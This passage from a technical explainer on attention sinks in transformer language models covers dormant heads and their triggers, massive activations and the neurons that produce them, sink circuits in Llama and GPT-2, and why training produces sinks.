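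Most heads in large models have no known function, so it is hard to say when they should be active. Guo and colleagues therefore started with a very small model and a task where this is known in advance.

### A task with three triggers

Their task, Bigram-Backcopy, uses a vocabulary of 64 characters. Each sequence begins with a BOS token, and two rules then produce the characters one by one:

- After an ordinary character, the next one is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character. These probabilities come from counts of character pairs in a sample of Shakespeare.
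- After a trigger, the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger. The triggers are the three most frequent characters, which are "t", "e" and the space.

For example, if "h" is followed by "e", the next character must be "h" again. The character after that is drawn at random, using the probabilities for what follows "h".

The first rule depends only on the current character, so the MLP layer can apply it using the residual stream at that position. The second depends on the previous character, so it requires an attention head, the only component that can bring in information from another position.

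Guo and colleagues trained a model with one attention head and one MLP layer until its predictions were nearly optimal. The head mostly attended to BOS at ordinary characters, but at triggers it attended to the preceding character, which the model has to copy.

The researchers then set the output of the attention head and the MLP layer to zero, one at a time. The model needed the head only after the three trigger characters. Without it, predictions after triggers became worse than random guesses, but predictions after the other 61 characters were as good as before. Without the MLP layer, predictions after those 61 characters were close to random, but predictions after triggers were still much better than random.

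A simplified version of the model explains why the head has to be dormant at those 61 characters, rather than merely free to be. At an ordinary character $v$, the model's final scores for the next character are

$$\log p_v + o$$

where $p_v$ lists the correct probabilities, which the MLP layer has learned, and $o$ is the head's output. Softmax turns $\log p_v$ back into exactly $p_v$. If $o$ raises some of the 64 scores more than others, the prediction gets worse. The best thing the head can do is add nothing.

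There are exceptions to the learned pattern: in some sequences, ordinary characters attended to a trigger instead of BOS. A trigger always follows an ordinary character, except perhaps at the very start of a sequence, so the head never has to copy a trigger. A trigger's value vector can therefore be close to zero too, and the simplified model sets it to zero. When Guo and colleagues trained a model without BOS, triggers and delimiters seemed to take over as sinks, while the first character did not become one. In this task, then, a sink can be any token whose content the head never needs, even if it doesn't come first.

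### Why the sink's value vector is short

In the trained model, BOS had the shortest value vector of all the tokens in the example text, so even this small model shows the value-state drain seen in large ones. Guo and colleagues found that the value vector of BOS was already close to zero in one first-layer head of Llama 3.1 8B, before any attention had taken place.

A head could also output zero by spreading its attention over several tokens whose value vectors cancel out. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested which solution a head learns. They trained a single head to reproduce some tokens and output zero for others, depending on which side of a fixed boundary a token's vector fell. The tokens were random, so about half required an output of zero, and a permanently inactive head would have failed on the rest. In their runs, the head learned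 to use a sink with a value vector close to zero rather than cancellation.

They also proved that a head with a strong sink has little choice. Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, its output has a length of at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then the length of the sink's value vector satisfies

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

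In the four-token example from earlier, the first token had a weight of 0.993, the output had a length of at most 0.136, and the longest value vectors had length 5. The formula then limits the first token's value vector to a length of about 0.17. (It was 0.1.)

The bound doesn't show whether a real model relies on this, so Fesser and colleagues changed the value vectors of sinks in pretrained vision transformers. At sinks with very short value vectors, the results were what one would expect of a no-op. Replacing the vector with zero made little difference to the model's final representations, but both replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector and blocking attention to the sink disrupted them.

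The evidence from Llama 3.1 8B is less clear, because Cunningham and Muça Cirone's experiment showed that the sink's short value vectors together do help that model.

### The sink's score as a threshold

The four-token example also shows how a dormant head becomes active. The first token had a score of 6 and the other three had scores of 0, which gave the first token a weight of 0.993. Suppose the head now responds to the third token, whose score is 9 instead of 0. The exponentials of the scores are then about 403.4, 1, 8,103.1 and 1. The third token's weight becomes 0.95, and the first token's drops to 0.05. The maximum length of the head's output rises from 0.14 to about 4.8.

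The first token's own score is still 6. It lost its weight only because another token scored higher, so the head doesn't need a separate mechanism for detecting that it has nothing to do. If the remaining tokens score low enough to ignore, the weight of the matching token $m$ is

$$\alpha_{im} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_{i1} - s_{im}}}$$

The first token's score therefore acts as a gradual threshold. The matching token would get a weight of only 0.05 with a score of 3, and 0.50 with a score of 6. Within about three points of the threshold, the head is only partly active.

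### A head that responds to apostrophes

A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, works in a similar way. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), which shares some authors with the work on over-mixing, first described it. The head attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. The model reads "I'm" as three tokens, "I", an apostrophe and "m", and only "m" attends to the apostrophe.

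In the example text, BOS had an attention score of about 2 at every position. An apostrophe directly before the current token scored about 7, and all other tokens scored between about 0 and −12. The five-point gap gives the apostrophe about 99% of the attention split between it and BOS.

The BOS score comes mostly from one pair of coordinates in the query and key vectors. Gemma represents position by rotating such pairs, each at its own speed. This pair, which rotates very slowly, adds about 25 to the query-key product when the key belongs to BOS and subtracts about 86 when it belongs to any other token. After division by $\sqrt{d}$, which is 16 in this model, these become about +1.6 and −5.3. Every other token therefore scores about seven points lower than BOS on this pair, and for an apostrophe in the right place, other coordinates have to make up the difference.

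This default has a limited range, because even the slow pair turns by about a quarter of a circle over Gemma's context of 8,000 tokens. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* predicts that the mechanism would stop working in much longer texts.

Barbero and colleagues later measured the head's value vectors on a short text and found that BOS had the shortest and the apostrophe had the longest. They compare the head to an "if-else" statement and call it a real-world example of Bigram-Backcopy. The resemblance is not exact, because the head in the toy model copies the character before the trigger, while the head in Gemma copies the trigger itself. Neither paper reports how ablating the head changes Gemma's predictions, so the benefit of moving this information is unclear.

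The head's trigger is so simple partly because the head is in the first layer. No earlier attention has moved information between positions, so the head can respond only to the tokens themselves and where they are.

### Induction heads on text with and without repeats

An induction head's trigger can be much further away, since it is an earlier occurrence of the current token. Elhage and colleagues had described how these heads, in small models, attend to the first token when there is no earlier occurrence. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) shows the same behavior in GPT-2 small, using a sequence that appears twice in a row. The head with the strongest induction pattern, head 1 in layer 5, mostly attended to BOS during the first copy of the sequence. During the second copy, it mostly attended to the token that had come after the current token in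 the first.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) compares the dormant and active states in GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Llama 3 8B. On ordinary text, three induction heads in GPT-2, including the one in layer 5, gave BOS between 79% and 97% of their attention. Li then used sequences of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. During the first copy, induction heads still attended to BOS. During the second, they gave between 84% and 93% of their attention to the token that an induction head should copy.

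To check that the change was specific to induction heads, Li used the Kreiss constant, which measures how much an attention pattern can temporarily amplify differences between tokens when applied repeatedly. For induction heads in GPT-2, the constant roughly doubled on repeated text, from 1.0–1.6 to 2.0–2.8. Heads that attend to the previous token, which are active on any text, showed no such increase.

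Across all heads, the increase correlated with the strength of a head's induction pattern at 0.43 in GPT-2 and 0.44 in Pythia, but at only 0.18 in Llama 3 8B, the largest of the three models.

Experiments that train small models from scratch suggest when a head learns to be dormant. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) uses sequences of random tokens that end with a cue matching an earlier token, followed by the token that came after that earlier one. Only the last token is predictable. When training penalized errors on that token alone, the heads learned the task but formed almost no sinks. The paper explains that nothing in training pushed the model to keep its predictions even across the random tokens. A head's stray output there did not increase the training loss, so the head was not pushed to become dormant. The simplified Bigram-Backcopy model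 is consistent with this, since its head has to add nothing only because any other output would make a prediction worse.

More complicated mechanisms seem to include dormant heads too. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) traces how a language model continues a series of sums whose answers are all off by one. Many of the heads involved attend to BOS, mostly at positions that don't affect the answer.

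### A head that is active on code

The best-known example in a large model is head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, counting both from zero. Guo and colleagues found that this head attended almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia articles, but to a variety of tokens on code from GitHub.

Guo and colleagues then set the head's value vectors to zero. This made the model's predictions significantly worse on code but had little effect on Wikipedia text. If they had tested the head only on encyclopedia articles, both its attention map and the ablation would have suggested that the head was unnecessary.

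But "code" is a much vaguer trigger than an apostrophe. By layer 16, the residual stream contains information that earlier heads have collected from the whole text, so the head could be responding to the fact that the text is a program. It could also be responding to something specific that is common in programs, such as brackets or indentation. Code also often repeats names, so a head that responds to repetition would look like a code head in this comparison. The experiment compares whole sequences, so it doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If the trigger is something specific, the head should be dormant at many tokens of code and active at a few tokens of prose.

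The conditions are different for two other heads in the same layer. Head 28 is more active on Wikipedia text and more dormant on code. Head 20 is dormant on some inputs and active on others, but Guo and colleagues saw no difference between Wikipedia text and code. They write that many heads depend on context in a similar way, and that they focused on head 25 because its trigger was easy to interpret. Head 25 is therefore probably a clearer case than most.

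Researchers have studied few other heads this closely. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, writes that heads in language models "frequently" aggregate context after a trigger and use a sink otherwise. The two real examples are this head and the apostrophe head in Gemma. Together with the induction heads, they show that some heads switch this way, but not how many.

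### How often heads are fully dormant

A survey of all 1,024 heads in Mistral 7B suggests that a clean switch between two states is uncommon. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded attention from 102,400 token positions in four novels. The tokens Oskin counted as sinks included BOS, line breaks, the first 64 positions and any token that received more than 5% of all attention.

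Sinks received 60% of all attention. Oskin then calculated how often each head gave sinks at least 90% of its attention. The median head did so at only 3.8% of positions. A quarter of the heads did so at more than 22.6% of positions, and another quarter at less than 0.4%.

So most of Mistral's heads are rarely dormant by this measure, even though they give sinks much of their attention. If the sinks' value vectors are close to zero, a head that gives them 60% of its attention still adds 40% of what it would otherwise add. This matches the middle range in the four-token example, where no token is far above or below the threshold. If anything, the broad definition of a sink makes heads look more dormant than they are. But a head that is active only on code would have looked dormant throughout these novels, and other models may behave differently.

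It is also hard to say what most heads do when they are active. Oskin sorted the attention that did not go to sinks into twelve categories, such as attention to the previous token or to an earlier occurrence of the current one. In the median head, the largest category made up only 23% of this attention. Only one head in the model came close to having a single function. A head with several functions probably has several triggers, and a researcher who finds one may miss the rest.

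Even so, attention to sinks is not interchangeable with attention to other tokens. Oskin moved this attention from the sinks to the 64 most recent tokens, spreading it evenly among them. In the first layer and in layer 8, this harmed the model's predictions more than removing the head. One would expect this kind of harm if attention to a sink is a no-op.

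## How does a model turn the first token into a sink?

A head can use the first token as its default only if that token reliably has a high attention score and a value vector with a small norm. The model computes both from the token's residual stream. In many models, an early MLP layer makes a few coordinates of that stream very large.

In 2024, Sun and colleagues named these values "massive activations". In Llama 2 7B, they appear in only two of the 4,096 coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. In one example, their sizes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. Loosely defined, a massive activation has a size above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

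The values barely depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest one averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. To test whether the values affect the model's performance, Sun and colleagues changed them only in the layer where they first appear. Replacing them with their averages left perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47 and accuracy on five benchmarks at 68.9%. Setting them to zero made perplexity too large to compute and cut accuracy to 36.8%. Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did not hurt performance.

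Researchers concluded that massive activations work as biases, which are constants that a network adds regardless of its input. A bias is normally a stored parameter, but here the model has to compute the constant again for each text, from whatever token comes first.

In Llama 2 13B, setting them to zero raised perplexity on books to 4,759. The same model reached a similar perplexity, 5,158, on a book when a sliding window discarded the first tokens. The set-ups differ, but both interventions probably break the same mechanism.

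### Detecting the first position

Llama models don't add a position signal to the residual stream. Their rotary encoding changes only queries and keys, which make no difference at the first token because it can attend only to itself, with a weight of one. Peng and colleagues argue that the model recognizes the first token through this self-attention. Every head outputs the token's own value vector at the first position, but at later positions it outputs an average of several different value vectors, which tends to be shorter.

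They estimate the effect with a simple model in which all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine $c$ with a common direction. The expected squared length of a head's output is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o_i \rVert^2 = c^2 + (1 - c^2)\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^2$$

At the first token the sum is 1, so the output has length 1. If $c$ is 0.6 and a later token spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens, the length is about 0.61. In Llama 3.1 8B without BOS, the output of the first attention layer had a length of 0.87 at the first token, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th.

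The second token's output is only 6% shorter than the first's, so length alone would distinguish them poorly, but the output's direction also helps. At the first position, the attention layer applies the same fixed linear map in every text, and training can adapt that map to push almost any token in one direction. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed each vocabulary item at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and at least 98% of the items developed massive activations in every model. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed since the start of training.

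*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), which Peng and colleagues summarize, tested this directly. Preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens turned it into a sink, and so did increasing the variance of its attention output. Increasing only the norm of its representation did not. The early layers therefore seem to detect a token whose attention output isn't mixed with information from other tokens, and the first token is normally the only one that has to be in this state.

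Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that periods and line breaks, much like the first token, attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which would explain why some models have a second sink at one of these tokens.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Llama 2 7B distinguishes the first token from the others. Heads in its first layer match a token poorly with itself, so tokens attend to others when they can, but the first token can attend only to itself. A single neuron in the following MLP layer then separates first tokens from all others perfectly. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer, and it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly it responds to a pattern in the input. Yona and colleagues saw this first-layer behavior only in Llama 2, so other models may detect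 the position somewhat differently.

### Writing the massive activations

Massive activations appear in the output of the second layer's MLP in Llama 2 7B and the seventh layer's MLP in Qwen3 8B. Later layers typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, so the residual stream carries the values forward almost unchanged.

The MLP's input is normalized and contains no values in the thousands. It can still produce them because each neuron in Llama and similar models multiplies two functions of the same input $h$. If neuron $n$ has two sets of input weights, $g_n$ and $u_n$, and an output vector $w_n$, the layer's output is

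$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_n \text{SiLU}(g_n \cdot h)\,(u_n \cdot h)\,w_n$$

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. A feature of size $x$ that reaches both factors contributes in proportion to $x^2$.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that in Llama 2 7B, the output in each affected coordinate $k$ is approximately

$$\text{MLP}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

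where $\lambda_k$ is a large constant and $s$ is nearly the same direction for all the affected coordinates. If the input matches $s$ twice as well, all the massive activations become four times as large, and the ratios between them stay the same. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$, so nothing unusual happens to them.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, object that this derivation treats SiLU as if it left every number unchanged. SiLU came close to doing so in only one of the six models they examined, Llama 2 7B. They derive a similar square law without the assumption and attribute the trigger to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is coordinate 894, which in one example was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four.

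To test this, they fed random vectors into the MLP. The output had massive activations when the vector's largest number was in coordinate 894, but not when it was in coordinate 0 or 1742. They found a coordinate with this effect in all six models, though in some the trigger is a large negative value.

Very few neurons produce the large outputs that turn the first token into a sink. Mao and colleagues identified neurons 7890 and 10411 in the second layer of Llama 2 7B from the model's weights. Yona and colleagues had already found the same two by looking for neurons with large outputs at BOS and setting them to zero. Both groups also identified neurons 198 and 2427 in two related models, Llama 3 8B and a DeepSeek model built on an 8B Llama.

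Oh and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B depends more on the five most active of these neurons than on the thousands of others in the same layer. When they set the five neurons' input weights to zero, about 0.0005% of the model's parameters, average perplexity on three data sets rose from 8.2 to 123. When they instead kept those five and set the input weights of all the other neurons in the layer to zero, perplexity rose only to 21.

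Models can build massive activations without this kind of MLP. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained one model with linear layers in place of its MLPs and another with only attention layers. Both developed massive activations, but these built up gradually over many layers and reached 600 to 700, compared with about 3,800 in the standard model.

### What normalization leaves

Before each attention or MLP layer, the model rescales a token's residual stream $h$ to a fixed length:

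$$\tilde{h} = \sqrt{D}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $D$ is the number of coordinates. (Learned scaling factors follow, which are left out here.) For an ordinary token, this gives coordinates with a typical size of about 1.

Normalization has a very different result at the first token. Massive activations of 2,622 and 1,547 account for almost all of the vector's length of about 3,044. Normalization turns them into about 55 and 33, and a coordinate of 0.2 into 0.004. The next layer therefore receives two large numbers and almost no information about which token it was.

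The other two values in that example, 802 and 477, presumably belonged to the period or line break. They are less than a third as large, but the ratio between them is nearly the same, so normalization also turns them into 55 and 33. The two sinks become nearly identical, although one began as a word and the other as a punctuation mark. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed this in Llama 2 7B, where the cosine similarity between such tokens approached 1 after the second layer's MLP.

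Making a massive activation even larger also has little effect, since normalization removes the difference. When the same researchers trained a model without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, its largest activation tripled to 12,275, but its sink rate fell from 46% to 34%.

### Keys, queries and values

A head computes the first token's key from this nearly constant vector, so the key is essentially a fixed combination of two rows of the head's key matrix, whatever the text. Training can then adjust the head's queries to that one key.

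Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in heads with a strong sink, queries from ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink's key than to other tokens' keys, while in heads without a sink, the distances are about equal. Sun and colleagues had earlier averaged the attention scores over all heads in Llama 2 7B. From the third layer on, scores between ordinary tokens tended to be negative, while scores for the sinks were slightly positive. In the four-token example, this looks more like scores of 0, −6, −6 and −6 than 6, 0, 0 and 0. The first token gets most of the attention largely because the queries match the other tokens poorly.

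If this account is right, a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from the other keys. In the training runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the sink rate rose from 4% with 8 dimensions per head to 46% with 128. It still rose from 11% to 46% when they used fewer heads as they made each head larger, keeping the total number of dimensions constant.

A constant key also gives earlier layers a simple way to switch a head off. Suppose a neuron adds the vector $a\,w$ to the residual stream at token $i$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation and $w$ its output vector. Ignoring normalization, this changes the first token's score by

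$$\Delta s_{i1} \approx \frac{a\,(W_Q w) \cdot k_1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $W_Q$ is the head's query matrix. Since $k_1$ is almost the same in every text, a given neuron always pushes the head in the same direction. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) described such attention-deactivation neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They turn heads off by raising attention to the first token.

In the earlier example of an active head, the matching token had a weight of 0.95. A neuron that raised the first token's score from 6 to 12 would cut that weight to about 0.05, making the head dormant despite the match. A head may therefore be dormant because no token was relevant or because an earlier layer raised the first token's score.

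The sink's value vector depends on the same two large numbers. It is roughly 55 times one row of the head's value matrix plus or minus 33 times another, so it is short if both rows are short or if the two terms nearly cancel. These rows contribute little to the value vectors of ordinary tokens, which have no massive activations. Training could therefore shorten the sink's value vector in each head without changing those of other tokens much.

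The vector is short, but it is nearly the same every time. Sun and colleagues split the attention output of a layer in Llama 2 7B into the contributions from the sinks and from other tokens. The sinks' contribution was nearly identical at every token and very similar across texts. They therefore see a sink as a way to add a constant bias to the attention output, as well as a bias in the residual stream.

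This is compatible with a no-op if the constant is small. It would also explain why shrinking the sink's value vectors made Llama 3.1 8B worse at predicting text. But the head multiplies the constant by the first token's attention weight. If that weight is 0.99 when the head is dormant and 0.05 when it is active, the bias nearly disappears whenever the head is active, so "constant" describes dormant heads better than active ones.

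### Removal in the last layers

One or a few layers near the end of the network cancel the massive activations by adding values of about the same size and the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 31 of 32 does this.

The model probably removes the massive activations because it normalizes the residual stream once more before it predicts the next token. If they were still there, that step would shrink everything else at the first position to almost nothing, and the prediction for the second token would be nearly the same whatever the first token was. This would matter little when every text starts with BOS, but it would make predictions much worse when texts start with ordinary words.

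In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) traced the signals behind sinks to a subspace that has very little influence on which word the model predicts. A model can store large values there without directly favoring particular words, but those values would still affect the final normalization.

### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 can recognize the first token more directly, because it adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. When Gu and colleagues swapped the first position's vector with another position's in GPT-2 XL, the sink moved to that other position.

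*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the rest of the circuit in the smallest GPT-2 model. The first MLP layer turns the first position's vector into massive activations in coordinates 138, 378 and 447. GPT-2 also adds the same learned bias $b$ to every query in a head. Each score therefore includes a term proportional to $b \cdot k_j$, where $k_j$ is the key of the token receiving attention, and this term is the same for every query. The massive activations make it large for the first token, which raises that token's score at every later position.

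They tested each step on 300 texts of 40 tokens, including prose, math problems and code. They measured the average attention that the last 20 tokens gave to the first one in layers 4 to 11:

| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the BOS embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP's position signals for positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
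| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Zero the key weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

The two changes to the position signal eliminate the sink, reducing attention to the first token to about the 0.034 it would receive if attention were spread evenly. The content of BOS has almost no effect on the sink. A substantial sink remains without the query biases or the three key weights, so the circuit must have other parts.

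Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that many models with sinks lack one or more of these components. Llama, for example, has no learned position vectors. Mistral differs from both because its first-position sink depends on the BOS embedding. Different circuits can produce the same attention pattern, so a method that removes the sink from one model may have no effect in another.

### Repeated tokens mistaken for the first

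Llama's way of detecting the first token has a weakness. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a single word, could start producing unrelated text, some of it memorized from its training data. Yona and colleagues studied the same failure in open models and traced it to the sink circuit.

In a long run of one repeated token, each token attends mostly to copies of itself. The copies have the same value vector in the first layer, so their average is that same vector, and the attention output is almost what the token would produce alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues proved that as the run gets longer, the last token's representation approaches that of the token by itself, even if other text comes before the run.

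The sink neurons then respond to the repeated tokens, which develop massive activations and draw attention away from the other tokens. This took about 1,000 repetitions in Llama 2 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Setting the sink neurons to zero reduced the unusually large vectors at both BOS and the repeated tokens. But when Gu and colleagues fed GPT-2 XL a single repeated token, its sink stayed on the first token, as expected for a model with learned position vectors.

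In Llama 2 7B, different heads in the first layer detect the first position for different groups of tokens. The text "Sch Com", made of two different tokens from the same group, produced unusually large vectors at both tokens.

To repair this, Yona and colleagues took the value a sink neuron has for the second token and held the neuron at that value at every position after the first. This stopped the failure in their examples and changed Llama 2's scores on five benchmarks by less than one point. The largest drop in the three models they patched was 1.8 points, on one benchmark for Llama 1. However, some tokens never triggered the failure no matter how often they were repeated, and it is still unknown how a misplaced sink leads a model to reproduce training data.

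### Can a model have one without the other?

Since massive activations provide the sink's key, removing them from a trained model should weaken the sink. Mao and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.2 1B by changing coordinate 894 at the first token, just before the MLP that writes the massive activations. On ten sentences, the first token normally received 89% of the attention in the next layer. Setting the coordinate to −7.5 or lower removed the massive activations and cut the share to about 46%. If each token in a ten-token text spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token would receive 29% on average, so part of the sink probably survived.

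Setting the coordinate to zero left the sink at full strength, even though tokens that don't become sinks also have values near zero there. Something else about the first token must therefore support the sink.

Models also differ in how much they depend on massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the original interventions on many more models. With BOS in place, setting massive activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.1 to almost 9,000 in Llama 2 7B, from 5.0 to 26 million in Mistral 7B, and from 10.9 to 110 in Falcon 7B. But perplexity rose only from 6.4 to 7.1 in Gemma 2 9B and from 6.1 to 6.2 in Phi-4, and it didn't change in OPT 6.7B. The researchers found no massive activations in one version of OLMo 2.

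Replacing the values with their averages did almost no harm in any of these models. So the finding that massive activations are constants holds up well, but the finding that models can't work without them does not.

Owen and colleagues found that the damage tended to be worst where massive activations appear suddenly and then stay level, as in Llama 2 7B. In Falcon 2 11B, where the activations grow in several steps, perplexity rose only from 4.9 to 5.3. This suggests a simpler explanation for some of the harmless cases, which is that later layers may rebuild the activations because the intervention removes them only where they first appear.

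Training new models avoids this problem. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models in the style of Llama on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the set-up at a time:

| Set-up | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
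| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

In the third model, the largest activation is below the original threshold of 100, but the sink rate is almost the same as in the standard model. A sink therefore doesn't require massive activations. The fourth model can't use normalization to turn large values into a constant vector, but its first token still becomes a sink, and its sink rate is the highest of all the models.

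In the last model, by contrast, the largest activation is ten times the standard one, but far fewer heads have a sink. Massive activations can supply a constant key, but each head still has to learn queries that match it.

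## Why does training produce this pattern?

Language models develop attention sinks even though training only adjusts their weights to lower the error in predicting the next token. Even a Pythia model with 14 million parameters has them. Sinks also appear early in training. When Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 under the default settings and became more common after that.

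Training a pretrained model to be a chatbot changes its sink rate little. In Llama 3 8B, the rate was 99.0% before this training and 98.9% afterward. The largest change among the four models compared was in Mistral 7B, where the rate fell from 97.5% to 88.3%. The explanation for attention sinks therefore has to come from pretraining, where the model learns to predict ordinary text.

### Conditions for a sink

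Sinks seem to form only when the model learns well. When Gu and colleagues lowered the learning rate, sinks appeared later and in fewer heads, even with extra training steps to compensate. With too little training data, the model overfitted and the sinks disappeared.

Weight decay has a less regular effect:

| Weight decay | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink rate | 15.2% | 18.2% | 41.1% | 37.7% | 6.1% | 0.01% |
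| Validation loss | 3.72 | 3.73 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 4.23 | 5.24 |

Sinks form even without weight decay, so weight decay doesn't cause them, but adding a moderate amount more than doubles their number. The model with the most sinks predicts text slightly worse than the model trained without weight decay, so a higher sink rate isn't a sign of a better model. At the highest weight decay settings, the model hardly learns and the sinks disappear.

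The training objective influences where the sink forms. In one variant, the first five tokens formed a prefix in which every token could attend to every other, and the model learned to predict only the tokens after the prefix. Sinks appeared among the prefix tokens instead of only at the first. This fits the idea that a sink forms at a position that every later token can attend to.

These experiments identify conditions under which sinks form, but they don't explain why reducing prediction error should lead to a high attention score and a short value vector at the same token.

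### Mutual reinforcement

Guo and colleagues propose that the BOS token's high attention score and small value vector reinforce each other. Their first evidence comes from Bigram-Backcopy, the toy task in which a head must copy a character after a trigger and add nothing elsewhere. The model's predictions were almost optimal after 1,000 training steps, but the BOS token's attention score kept rising until about step 100,000, and its value vector kept shrinking.

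To explain this, they analyze a simplified model from the point at which the MLP layer already predicts the ordinary characters correctly. At an ordinary character, the head gives BOS a score of $s$ and each of the $M$ other tokens a score of 0. If $\beta$ is the value vector of BOS and $r$ is the sum of the other tokens' value vectors, the head's output is

$$o = \frac{e^{s}\beta + r}{e^{s} + M}$$

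The model's scores are already correct, so this output is harmless only if it is zero or raises all 64 character scores by the same amount.

Suppose that $\beta$ is fixed at a harmless constant vector. The harm then comes only from $r/(e^s + M)$, which training can reduce by raising $s$. Once $s$ is large, this leftover output is proportional to $e^{-s}$. The extra prediction error grows with the square of the leftover, so the pressure to raise $s$ further is proportional to $e^{-2s}$:

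$$\frac{ds}{dt} \approx C e^{-2s}, \qquad s(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log t + \text{a bounded term}$$

where $t$ is training time. The score never stops growing, but it grows more and more slowly. A tenfold increase in training time adds about 1.15 to the score and makes the leftover output about 3.2 times smaller. To make it ten times smaller, the model needs a hundred times as much training. This is why a sink can keep getting stronger long after the loss curve looks flat.

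Now suppose instead that $s$ is fixed and training changes only $\beta$. The theorem shows that the value vector approaches

$$\beta^* = c\,\mathbf{1} - e^{-s} r$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $c$ is a constant. The term $-e^{-s}r$ cancels the other tokens' contribution. If the sink is strong, there is almost nothing to cancel, so only the harmless constant remains. For a vector that starts with 64 random coordinates, this constant part has about one eighth of the original length.

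The two processes are connected because the gradient on $\beta$ is multiplied by the attention weight of BOS. At a weight of 0.01, the contents of the BOS value vector barely affect the prediction, so training hardly changes them, but at 0.99 they add far more error and training removes them much faster. As the value vector gets shorter, attending to BOS distorts the prediction less, so raising its attention score lowers the error.

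The same can't happen to other tokens, because the head needs their value vectors when it is active. In the toy task, an ordinary character's value vector must encode that character for when a trigger follows it.

### Stable states without a strong sink

The theorem also describes a stable state where this process can stop, in which all ordinary characters give BOS the same score $s$ and BOS's value vector is $\beta^*$. The head's output is then a constant vector, so the prediction is perfect.

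This holds for any value of $s$. At $s = 0$, BOS gets no more attention than any other token, but its value vector is long and exactly cancels the sum of all the others. The model predicts just as well without a strong sink. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and report that models trained on the task end up with a large $s$.

However, the weak-sink solution depends on the simplifying assumption that each character occurs equally often in every context, which keeps $r$ constant. In real sequences, $r$ changes from one position to the next, and a fixed value vector can't cancel a changing sum. A large $s$ works whatever the other tokens are, which is probably why training produces one.

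The proof also treats the two changes separately. It shows that the score grows while the value vector is fixed, and that the value vector shrinks while the score is fixed. In a real model, training changes both together, and the proof doesn't cover that case. The evidence that both changes still occur comes from simulations, which behaved much like the full one-layer transformer.

Even there, when the MLP layer was trainable, the value vector of BOS approached zero only with an extra trainable matrix added. Without that matrix, the value vector became a sizable constant bias. The theory therefore explains why a sink's value vector should become harmless better than why it should become short.

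### Training checkpoints of OLMo 7B

Unlike most developers, those of OLMo 7B release the model's intermediate checkpoints, so Guo and colleagues could follow its sinks through 449,000 training steps. They gave each checkpoint the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and examined layer 24. OLMo has no BOS token, but the first word and the first period both became sinks.

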